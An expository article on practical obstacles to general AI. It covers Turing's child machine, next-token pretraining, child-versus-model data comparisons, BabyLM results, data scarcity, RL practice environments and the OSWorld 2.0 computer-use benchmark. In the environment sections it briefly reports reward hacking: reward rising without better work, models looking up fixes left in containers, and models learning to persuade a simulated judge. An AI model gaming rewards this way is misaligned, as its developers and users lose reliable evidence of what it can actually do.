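# Practical obstacles to building generally intelligent AI: teaching, motivation and sensory input

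## What a learning machine has to be given

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of intellectual work people do. Attempts to build it now rely almost entirely on machine learning, in which engineers write a program that adjusts itself in response to data. The program can do very little until someone gives it material to learn from, a signal that marks success, and some input from the world. Each of these can be expensive or hard to get right. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI is a few years or decades away is about how serious these difficulties are.

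The problem is as old as the field. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, discussed it in papers of 1948, 1950 and 1951. These are still a good place to begin because he was specific about what a teacher would have to do.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a computer that could hold a typed conversation well enough to pass for a person. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the whole program by hand in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be mostly blank paper with little mechanism, and then educating it. He assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. The first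 such machine would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would have to build one, try teaching it, alter it and try again.

Turing had already attempted a crude version. In *Child machines*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the "P-type" machine of his 1948 report as a computer with an incomplete program. Tentative lines fill the gaps, and the teacher can send a "pain" signal to cancel them or a "pleasure" signal to make them permanent. Turing had no electronic computer to try this on, so he worked through the rules on paper. He was disappointed to find that the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He also thought it would be hard to turn it into a general-purpose computer without adding a systematic external memory, and with that memory it would no longer be the unorganised infant he had wanted to start from.

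By 1950 Turing could define punishment and reward exactly. A punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes them more likely. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". When engineers talk about motivating a system, they likewise mean a number that alters its future behaviour.

Turing also saw that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only means of communication, their number limits how much information the pupil can receive. His example was a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text and taking a blow for every wrong guess. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one of twenty-six equally likely letters takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so a poem of a thousand letters would need several thousand answers. Turing therefore wanted other,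 "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a language, so that far fewer rewards would be needed.

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, describes a machine that would send and receive typed remarks. Turing proposed to entrust its education to "some highly competent schoolmaster" who was interested in the project but was not allowed detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. This restriction was presumably meant to stop the schoolmaster from programming the machine instead of teaching it.

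Turing left open what the machine should perceive. In his 1948 report he considered replacing a whole man part by part, with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, and letting the result roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Proudfoot quotes him calling this probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but also too slow and impracticable. He preferred a brain with almost no body, which could play chess and break codes. Languages looked less promising to him, since learning them seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. In 1950 he suggested either starting with something abstract such as chess, or buying the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. He was not much worried about a machine lacking eyes or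 legs, because Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

### From error to changed weights

The modern counterpart of the child machine is a neural network. It takes in numbers, which can represent text, an image or a sound, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. A large network has billions of multipliers, called weights. They start out random, and training consists of changing them.

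Take a network with a single weight, *w*, which multiplies the input. Suppose that *w* is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The network predicts 2. The training program squares the miss, which gives an error of 16, and works out how the error would change if *w* changed slightly. Here the slope is −16, so a larger *w* means a smaller error. The program then moves *w* a short way down the slope:

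new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises from 2 to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Further rounds bring *w* close to 3. A large network repeats the same cycle, but a procedure called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight at once, and each step usually averages over many examples.

A language model is a network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so the error is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1 and 0.7 if *p* was 0.5. No teacher has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the next token.

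Reinforcement learning (RL) covers the common case where nobody can supply the right answer but a person or program can judge an attempt. The system acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated office computer or a real kitchen. It picks actions using a rule called its policy, which is stored in the weights. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is a number that records how well the system did. Following Turing's principle of 1950, the training program calculates changes to the weights that make actions which led to higher reward more likely.

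### A library first and rewards afterwards

Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep many details secret, but the broad order of training is well known. Pretraining comes first and is traditionally the largest stage. The model predicts the next token across more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, often with images and sound mixed in. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is an awkward assistant because it may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good responses written by people or other models, using the same measure of error. After that comes RL, in which the model attempts mathematics problems, programming jobs or tasks on a computer. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model trained to imitate human ratings.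 In practice, developers repeat and mix these stages.

Turing's child machine learns from a teacher from the start, through reward and instruction. A frontier model first trains on a large body of text without a teacher, and receives rewards only afterwards. Turing's own argument about how little information rewards carry explains much of the change. An episode that ends in pass or fail provides at most one bit, however long it runs, and a network with random weights would hardly ever pass. Pretraining provides a graded error at every token. By the time rewards begin, the model can roughly follow instructions and produce plausible attempts, so training can use even one bit per episode to select among them. Pretraining has in effect become the main "unemotional" channel, though it carries other people's writing, which is seldom meant as a lesson for the model.

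Networks have learned to write fluently from text alone, although Turing guessed that language would be the least feasible subject for a machine without sense organs or legs. (The people who wrote the text had bodies, so this does not show that sensory experience contributes nothing.) His prediction that the teacher would be largely ignorant of what happens inside the machine has held up much better. Engineers can print out every weight of a model and still not know in detail how it arrives at an answer. But Turing meant his machine to go on learning for as long as anyone taught it, whereas a frontier model's weights normally stay fixed between releases. The model can use what a person types during a session, but the text is not available to it afterwards unless another part of the system stores it and supplies it again.

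### What counts as generally intelligent

How much these gaps matter depends on the goal, and researchers define the goal differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, based on a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. The ten include visual processing, auditory processing and long-term memory storage. Memory storage covers tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation or following a procedure learned earlier in the week. Motor skill and touch do not count, because the definition concerns the mind and not the quality of limbs or sensors.

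On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with both getting zero for memory storage. These totals are dated, and in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no scores for later models. The division of points has dated less. A text-only model could score at most 72 percent, because it would lose 20 points for sight and hearing and 8 more for working memory that involves images or sound. This way of counting is debatable, since Helen Keller would have lost many of the same points and nobody concludes that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a total can hide a crippling gap, since a system that scored 90 percent but had no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

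Other definitions are based on jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, counts a commercially available system as AGI if it meets two conditions. It must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In one respect this is a much higher bar than the first definition, since no single person performs at that level in every profession. The definition lists no mental abilities, but some of the jobs involve perception and memory. A radiologist has to see, an interpreter has to hear, and a lawyer has to keep track of a case for months. A system that did the lawyer's job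 by consulting its own written notes would pass, even if the notes didn't count as memory.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the best case for economic definitions of this kind, which is that they measure the consequence society cares about. It also gives the main objection, that economic value is not a cognitive property. Under the survey's cost limit, for example, a system could fail to be AGI because chips were expensive that year.

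Both definitions leave out physical ability, but some others include it. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not exempt physical work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, has its own list of ten faculties and includes motor movements among the outputs a system might produce. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme, from 2023, took a middle position. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it treated physical ability as adding to a system's generality but did not require it.

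| Definition | Perception | Lasting memory | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, sight and hearing | Yes | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear: motor movements are one listed output |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Where a job needs it | Where a job needs it | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Where the work needs it | Where the work needs it | Depends on how much physical work "most" includes |

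Such choices can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

One could also object that people are not general either. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes this view and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That measure again makes education important, whether or not the objection is right. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI research, argued for "educable systems" that start with modest built-in capabilities and can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted this as its practical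 goal. It is a good goal because intellectual work includes learning the next piece of work, so a system that could do only what its developers had prepared it for would fall short of AGI on any sensible definition. Physical work is better kept as a separate requirement, because a system might meet the intellectual standard years before a robot could clean a house.

### Teaching, motivating, sensing

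Once a goal is set, researchers can study the obstacles through experiments and cost records. For teaching, they can measure how much text and how many practice attempts a system needs to reach a given skill, what these cost to supply, and whether the system keeps what it learns on the job. For motivation, they need to check independently whether performance on the intended task improves as the reward rises, because training can increase the reward without improving the work. They also need to check whether the system learns anything when success is rare. For the senses, they can compare a system that has learned from text alone with one that also has images, sound or touch, to see which tasks only the second can perform and whether more text closes the gap.

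## Learning from human text, and how much data it takes

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token trillions of times. Each prediction has an error of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For example, given the sentence "Cows eat grass", with one token per word, a partly trained model might give "Cows" a probability of 0.001, because thousands of words can open a sentence, then 0.2 to "eat" and 0.5 to "grass". The errors are 6.9, 1.6 and 0.7, which add up to 9.2. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so 9.2 is also −ln 0.0001, the error for the whole sentence. The average error is 3.1 per word, about what the model would get if it chose among 22 equally likely words each time.

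A training step on this sentence raises all three probabilities slightly. The model uses the same weights for every other sentence, so the change may also affect what it predicts about sheep and hay.

### What prediction teaches

Predicting text well takes many kinds of knowledge, and the training program does not have to distinguish them. After "The keys on the table", a model that has learned English agreement gives "are" a higher probability than "is", which lowers its error. Knowledge of facts lowers error in the same way. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where only someone who knows the fact can expect "Tupelo".

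Predicting text sometimes requires reasoning. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a passage in which a key is moved from a drawer to a box, followed later by a question about where the key is. A model that relies on the association between keys and drawers will get this wrong, and training on the error pushes its weights towards keeping track of the move. But Yang and colleagues also point out that nearby words are usually enough to predict the answer, so training on ordinary text does little to make a model use earlier context. A model can therefore lower its error for a long time without learning to work out the answer as a reader would. This gives us reason to expect that training on prediction will produce some reasoning, but not that the reasoning will be reliable.

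People are worse than large models at predicting the next word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted more accurately how long people take to read each word. Oh and Linzen report that this relationship then reversed, because models had become better than human readers at predicting words, particularly proper names. They attribute this to memory. A large model retains facts and whole passages that it may have seen only a few times, and it can look back over thousands of words of the current text without forgetting any. Part of what a model gains from its training data is therefore an encyclopaedic memory that no child acquires, which matters when comparing models with children.

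### A child's words and a model's

Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of twelve. This is near the top of the plausible range. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 26 to 91 million by thirteen. For the machine, Oh and Linzen take Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and put its training text at up to 15 trillion words:

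15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

At the child's pace, hearing that much language would take 1.8 million years.

Meta counted tokens, though, and there are more tokens than words. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, got about 13 million tokens from every 10 million words. At that rate, Llama 3 was trained on about 11.5 trillion words, and the ratio falls to 115,000. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which raises the ratio to about 280,000. The developers of the most capable models no longer publish a figure. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers a competition held in 2023, put the gap at only three or four orders of magnitude, but training sets have grown a great deal since the models used for that estimate.

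None of these ratios is precise enough to quote to more than one significant figure. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, treats all such comparisons as illustrative, since web text is not speech addressed to a child, and children also see, touch and get answers. Counting the bytes that arrive through the senses changes the ratios considerably. The model and the child also learn different things. Llama 3's trillions of words covered law, medicine, programming and many languages, and no twelve-year-old could pass an exam in all of them. The numerator is also the amount of text a developer chose to use, rather than the amount a machine needs. Developers often train a small model on far more text than a larger one would need, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

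### Training on a child's allowance

A fairer test is to fix the number of words and see how much a machine can learn from them. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual academic competition that began in 2023, teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the larger set of text supplied by the organisers contains about 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from the simple-English Wikipedia, with adult dialogue making up the rest. Teams may use other text instead. In 2024 teams gained points by training on the same text many times, which no child does, and since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model sees, counting repeats, to ten times the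 word limit.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, each pair differing in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best small models across several years. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks, reached 81 percent with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries roughly matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on this test.

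Other skills lag far behind. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) introduced a model with a modified architecture. The model scored highest in the 100-million-word track on EWoK, a test of elementary world knowledge, but was still only ten points above chance.

| Skill and test | Words of text | Score (percent) | Guessing (percent) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common grammar (BLiMP) | 100 million | 86 | 50 | Bazin and colleagues |
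| Rarer constructions (PoSH-Bench) | 10 million | 65 | 50 | Bazin and colleagues |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 100 million | 60 | 50 | *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* |
| Where an object is after several moves (Entity Tracking) | 10 million | 17–29 | about 20 | Yang and colleagues |
| Everyday physical sense (GlobalPIQA) | 10 million | 36–41 | 37.5 | Yang and colleagues |

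The ranges in the last two rows cover ten high-ranking entries from 2026. Results are uneven even within grammar. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is", the verb of the main clause. A learner that moved whichever "is" came first would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues found that small models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and that going from 10 million words to 50 million did not help. In general, the models did most of their learning within the first 10 million words, and then improved mainly at things they could already do. In an award-winning study from the 2025 workshop, models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children on conversational norms, such as staying relevant.

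Researchers disagree about how to describe these results. Wilcox (2025) reviews the first round and concludes that a human-sized dataset is enough for robust linguistic generalisations, though models do not yet learn them by a mechanism that resembles a child's. Bazin and colleagues answer that no small model performs consistently at a human level on any grammar test. Both positions are defensible, since the first holds for constructions common in everyday text and the second gives weight to the rare ones, which linguists care about most. The lower rows of the table matter more for generally intelligent AI, because a system that produces correct sentences but loses track of where things are would be of little use.

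The competition has also tested ideas about teaching. In 2025, as in both previous years, many teams arranged the training text from easy to hard. Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the architecture or training objective worked better. A separate track let a larger model act as teacher. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Gul and colleagues ended this track after a year, partly because too few teams entered and partly because no entry had outperformed the models trained on text alone. Speech addressed to children did not clearly help either. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues cite, training on 4.3 million words of it produced the same grammar score as training on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to close the gap by imitating how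 children are taught, although a teacher may be more useful to a model that can already understand it.

The workshop for the 2026 round meets in Budapest in late October, so the current results come from the teams and the public leaderboard. Yang and colleagues report that on 8 September their model had the highest overall score in the 10-million-word track, 42.25, against 41.80 for the best outside entry. They credit the work to an automated research system, Qiushi Engine, that ran the experiments from start to finish. The overall score averages nine measures, including how well the model accounts for human reading times, so it is not the percentage of English a model has learned. On BLiMP the high-ranking entries scored between 67 and 73 percent, below GPT-BERT's 81. GPT-BERT predates the limit on repeated passes, which may explain part of the difference.

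### When good text runs short

Developers of large models have the opposite problem, in that they may run out of text. The best-known estimate, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024), puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projected that developers would train on a dataset of that size between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens equal about an eighth of the central estimate. The estimate excludes private messages and company documents, which are plentiful but mostly unavailable to developers.

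One remedy is to read the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models to find out what repetition is worth, and fitted a formula to the results:

effective data = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))]

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of extra passes after the first. Four passes (*R* = 3) are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, nearly as good as having four times as much. Ten passes are equivalent to only 7.8 times as much, and no number of passes exceeds 16 times. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would therefore be equivalent to one pass over about 1,100 trillion distinct tokens. That helps, but it is less than two doublings, and the industry has been multiplying the size of its training sets.

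The effect of rereading also depends on model size. Gülbahar and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion weights for ten passes over fixed amounts of text. Larger models had lower error on the training text, but with the smallest amounts of text, scores on some separate tests began to fall as the models grew. The large models were overfitting, meaning they were learning accidents of that particular text. Gülbahar and colleagues then tried using computation in another way, by running each token through the same block of weights up to 32 times. With 10 million words of text, this raised the average score on three tests to 46.2, from 45.1 for the best standard model, and the benefit peaked at 16 rounds. Computation can therefore replace some text, but at this scale it takes a lot of computation to replace a little text.

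Another remedy is synthetic text, which a model writes for other models to learn from. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a language model summarise the BabyLM text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. When they submitted the resulting model, it led the competition's multilingual track and scored 11 points above their baseline. They also made the model larger and used single characters as its input, so the synthetic text accounts for only part of the gain. Yang and colleagues added compact restatements of the source text. They found that restating a passage and repeating it word for word taught their models to use context in different ways, and that which was better depended on the relation the model had to learn.

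None of this can be counted straightforwardly as sample efficiency, because the model that wrote Qwenfant's summaries had read far more than a child could, and some of that reading reaches the small model through the summaries' wording and selection of content. The problem is more serious for a frontier developer, which has no model trained on more text to draw on. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones, rare material disappears first and the text eventually degenerates. Their result applies to indiscriminate reuse. Synthetic text is more dependable when something other than the model that wrote it can check it, as a program can check a calculation, because the check adds information that the model did not reliably have. Useful synthetic text is therefore easier to produce in mathematics and programming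 than in history.

### Is the appetite for data a fundamental defect?

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. Some researchers regard it as the essence of intelligence. Saldaña Ulloa cites the French AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to what the learner starts with and what it experiences. On that definition, a machine that needs 100,000 childhoods' worth of text is fundamentally different from a person, and adding more text would hide that flaw without fixing it.

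Developers of large models can reply that they train one set of weights and copy it, whereas every child has to learn to read individually. If 100 million people use a model that has read 15 trillion words, that is 150,000 words per user, about the length of a long novel. This is a convincing answer about expense, but it doesn't help with subjects on which little text exists, such as a company's unwritten procedures, a disease with forty known patients, or anything discovered last month. Much professional work involves subjects like these, and people manage it with a few cases and some advice.

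Another defence is that the comparison ignores evolution. Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over a very long time, while a network starts from random weights, so pretraining has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and upbringing. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted him, because models trained on only as much language as a child receives still fail on the constructions his argument relies on. They also make clear that this does not prove him right.

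Evolution cannot have given humans anything like a library, because the genome is too small. Its roughly three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold less than a gigabyte, while Llama 3's training text would fill tens of thousands of times that. Evolution also cannot have prepared humans for every specific skill. Children learn to read even though writing is only about five thousand years old, which Saldaña Ulloa notes is too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for it. Humans more likely inherit a good way of learning, in a compact form. If so, evolution explains why children need so much less text than language models, but the gap is not inevitable. A learning machine could have a much better starting point, since every newborn has one. The BabyLM results suggest that engineers should look for it in architectures and training objectives, but the improvements found there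 so far have raised scores by a few points, not reduced the data needed by a factor of a thousand.

The most important reply is that a large model can learn from a few examples once pretraining is over. Shown three invoices filed under a firm's private codes, it can often file a fourth correctly with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it can require as few examples as a person would need. But a model needs a lot of training data to develop this ability. Charpentier and colleagues found that it does not emerge robustly in BabyLM models. They cite earlier work that attributes the ability partly to components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In that work, these components appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 20 to 40 childhoods' worth of words.

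Slow learning from a great deal of text therefore produces a system that learns some things fast, much as evolution did, and it would be wrong to judge the finished system only by the data used to train it. It is less certain how widely this fast learning applies. It works best when a new task resembles something in the training text, and by itself it does not last beyond the session. For the many kinds of work that people have written about at length, poor sample efficiency now seems to raise the cost of training more than it limits what a system can learn. It remains a serious weakness for skills that nobody has written down, which a system can acquire only by practising.

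## Building environments in which a system can practise

A language model needs an environment to practise in. This is usually a software package containing files and programs for the model to work on, one or more tasks, and a verifier that scores each attempt. Pretraining can use existing text, but people have to build environments specifically for practice, and these have become a considerable expense.

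### One coding environment and one attempt

Environments for programming are among the most plentiful. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business around the start of 2026 for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. They report that such an environment usually holds a repository (a project's files and the history of changes to them) from a time when the project had a known bug. The repository often sits in a container, a sealed copy of an operating system with the necessary programs installed, so that the model's actions don't affect anything outside it.

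Suppose the project is an invoicing program, and the task description says that customers who pay in three instalments are charged the wrong total. The model can search and edit the files and run commands, but it cannot see the tests the verifier will use.

The model searches for "instalment" and finds a function that divides the total by the number of payments and rounds to the nearest cent. It runs the function on $100 and gets three payments of $33.33, which add up to $99.99. It changes the function to round up, and now the payments add up to $100.02. It changes the function again so that the last payment makes up the difference, and gets $33.33, $33.33 and $33.34. It then runs the project's tests and reports that the job is finished.

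At this point the harness, the program that manages the attempt, copies in the hidden tests. Some, such as one that splits $20 into seven payments, failed before the repair and should now pass. Others passed before the repair and show whether the model has broken anything else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The harness then deletes the container, and the next attempt starts from a fresh copy with the bug still in place.

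The reward becomes useful when there are other attempts to compare it with. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model tries the same task many times, and the training program calculates for each attempt

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) If all 64 attempts pass or all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so builders try to match task difficulty to the model's ability.

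### What makes a domain easy to practise in

Programming suits this method because a computer can check success, the harness can restore the exact starting state, and many short attempts can run at once. Restoring the starting state ensures that differences in outcome come from what the model did rather than from changed circumstances. With 1,000 copies and attempts of 20 minutes, a developer gets 72,000 scored attempts a day. If each attempt took two years, the model would be obsolete before the first results arrived.

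In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that replayable practice, which he calls "grindability", matters as much as checkable success. His evidence is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Success there looks easy to check, since an online order either goes through or does not, but progress has been slower than in programming. Patel argues that this is because a thousand agents cannot all rehearse the same purchase on Amazon, which would detect and block them. A developer can build a private copy of the site instead, but that takes a lot of labour. The underlying problem is poor sample efficiency, since a learner that needed only five purchases to get the idea could practise on the real site.

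The table applies these conditions to four kinds of work, with computer use split in two because a private copy changes the answer.

| Work | Can success be checked? | Can the start be restored? | Can many copies run? | Length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mostly, with tests | Yes | Yes | Minutes to hours |
| Computer use on live sites | Often | No, an order stays placed | No, sites block it | Minutes to hours |
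| Computer use on private copies | Often | Yes | Yes | Minutes to hours |
| Running a business | Yes, but late | No | No | Years |
| Winning a court case | Yes, by the verdict | No | No | Months to years |

For businesses and court cases, Patel adds that nobody can rerun events thousands of times with slightly different actions to find out which decision made the difference. Human founders and barristers can't do this either, yet they become good at their jobs after a few cases, helped by general experience and by rehearsing parts of the work. Law students argue invented cases in moot courts, and a model could do the same in front of a simulated judge, although it might learn what persuades the simulation rather than a real judge. A system might therefore still become competent in the areas in the lower rows of the table, but it would have to learn from very few real cases or acquire most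 of the skill elsewhere.

### Computer use as a test case

In June 2026, the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a test of how well AI agents use computers. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes its 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old-fashioned web portal. It must follow the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The evidence also contains an inconsistency, which the agent should raise with the user, played by a language model that answers from a fixed set of facts.

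To make such tasks repeatable, the group hosts its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and starts each task from a controlled state. Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints for testing the final result. An agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while its partial score is the average credit it earns across checkpoints. The two measures can differ a great deal. If an agent had a 95 percent chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95 percent, but it would fully complete only 25 percent of the tasks (0.95²⁷).

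The best system at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. It scored 83.5 percent on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Completion rates fell as tasks got longer, and none of the models compared by length finished a task of more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task.

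Newer models do better, but few of their results are comparable with those from June, because a second release in August changed both tasks and grading. The tracking site Steel.dev lists these full-completion scores:

| System | Fully completed (percent) | Who ran the test | Comparison with June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | The benchmark's makers | Starting point |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | Snorkel AI | Same limit of 500 steps, release not stated |
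| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | Snorkel AI | Same limit of 500 steps, release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | Meta, its developer | August release, Meta's own harness |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | Anthropic, its developer | Not comparable, tasks and grading modified |

The Snorkel AI runs are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark and built neither model. They suggest that the rate of full completion rose by about half within a few months. Partial scores are much higher. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 percent in June, and Opus 5 scored 68.3 percent in Snorkel AI's run. Steel.dev gives only a partial score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 72.6 percent on the tasks that run offline, which doesn't show how many tasks the model finished.

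These results support part of Patel's argument. Models are now good at short tasks on ordinary software, which are the easiest to copy and replay. But checking success is harder than he implies. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* asks for the shortest walking route, and a verifier that looked only at the waypoints would also accept a driving route. To catch such mistakes, a coding agent wrote tests for each verifier, two people worked through each task, and several leading models then attempted it. About 12 percent of the total score still depends on a language model's judgement.

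According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents handle individual actions such as clicking well, but they fail because they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives midway, guess when they should ask, and stop without checking their work. Some of this can be improved without training. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.7-Plus a harness in which one copy of the model plans the next step, another carries it out, and a third inspects the result before anything is recorded. Full completion rose from 2.8 to 8.3 percent. The harness also allowed a different mix of tools from the official test, so better record-keeping may not account for the whole gain.

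### What environments cost and who builds them

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the typical price of a replica website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. A developer pays once and can reuse the replica for later models. Faithful copies of complicated products cost more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of Slack, the workplace messaging program. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much as shared use.

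At those prices, the tasks can easily cost more than the site. A $20,000 replica might support 200 tasks, which at $1,000 each would cost $200,000, ten times as much as the replica. The labour of building websites is therefore a smaller part of the problem than Patel suggests. Much of the money goes to people who know what a realistic job looks like and can specify what counts as completing it.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

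64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

Five training runs would cost $2,400, twelve times the price of a $200 task. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in persuading customers to buy expensive ones. Mechanize's result also depends on the token price, since at $3 per million tokens the five runs would cost $480 in total. Even so, the calculation shows why a cheap task with a faulty verifier can be poor value.

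The builders include specialist start-ups, older data companies that used to sell human-labelled examples, and the AI developers' own staff. Software companies sometimes take part because they know their products best. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, so environments were still a small expense compared with computing.

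Quality remains a problem despite the money spent on environments. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that the hardest part of growing was managing the people who write tasks and checking their work. A builder may leave later versions of a repository in the container, where the model can look up the fix. One researcher at an AI laboratory complained that many people use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Verifiers can also give credit for work that does not meet the request, or reject a correct answer because of its formatting. In programming, tests may accept a fix that any experienced engineer would reject because it makes the code harder to maintain.

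### Getting models to build the environments

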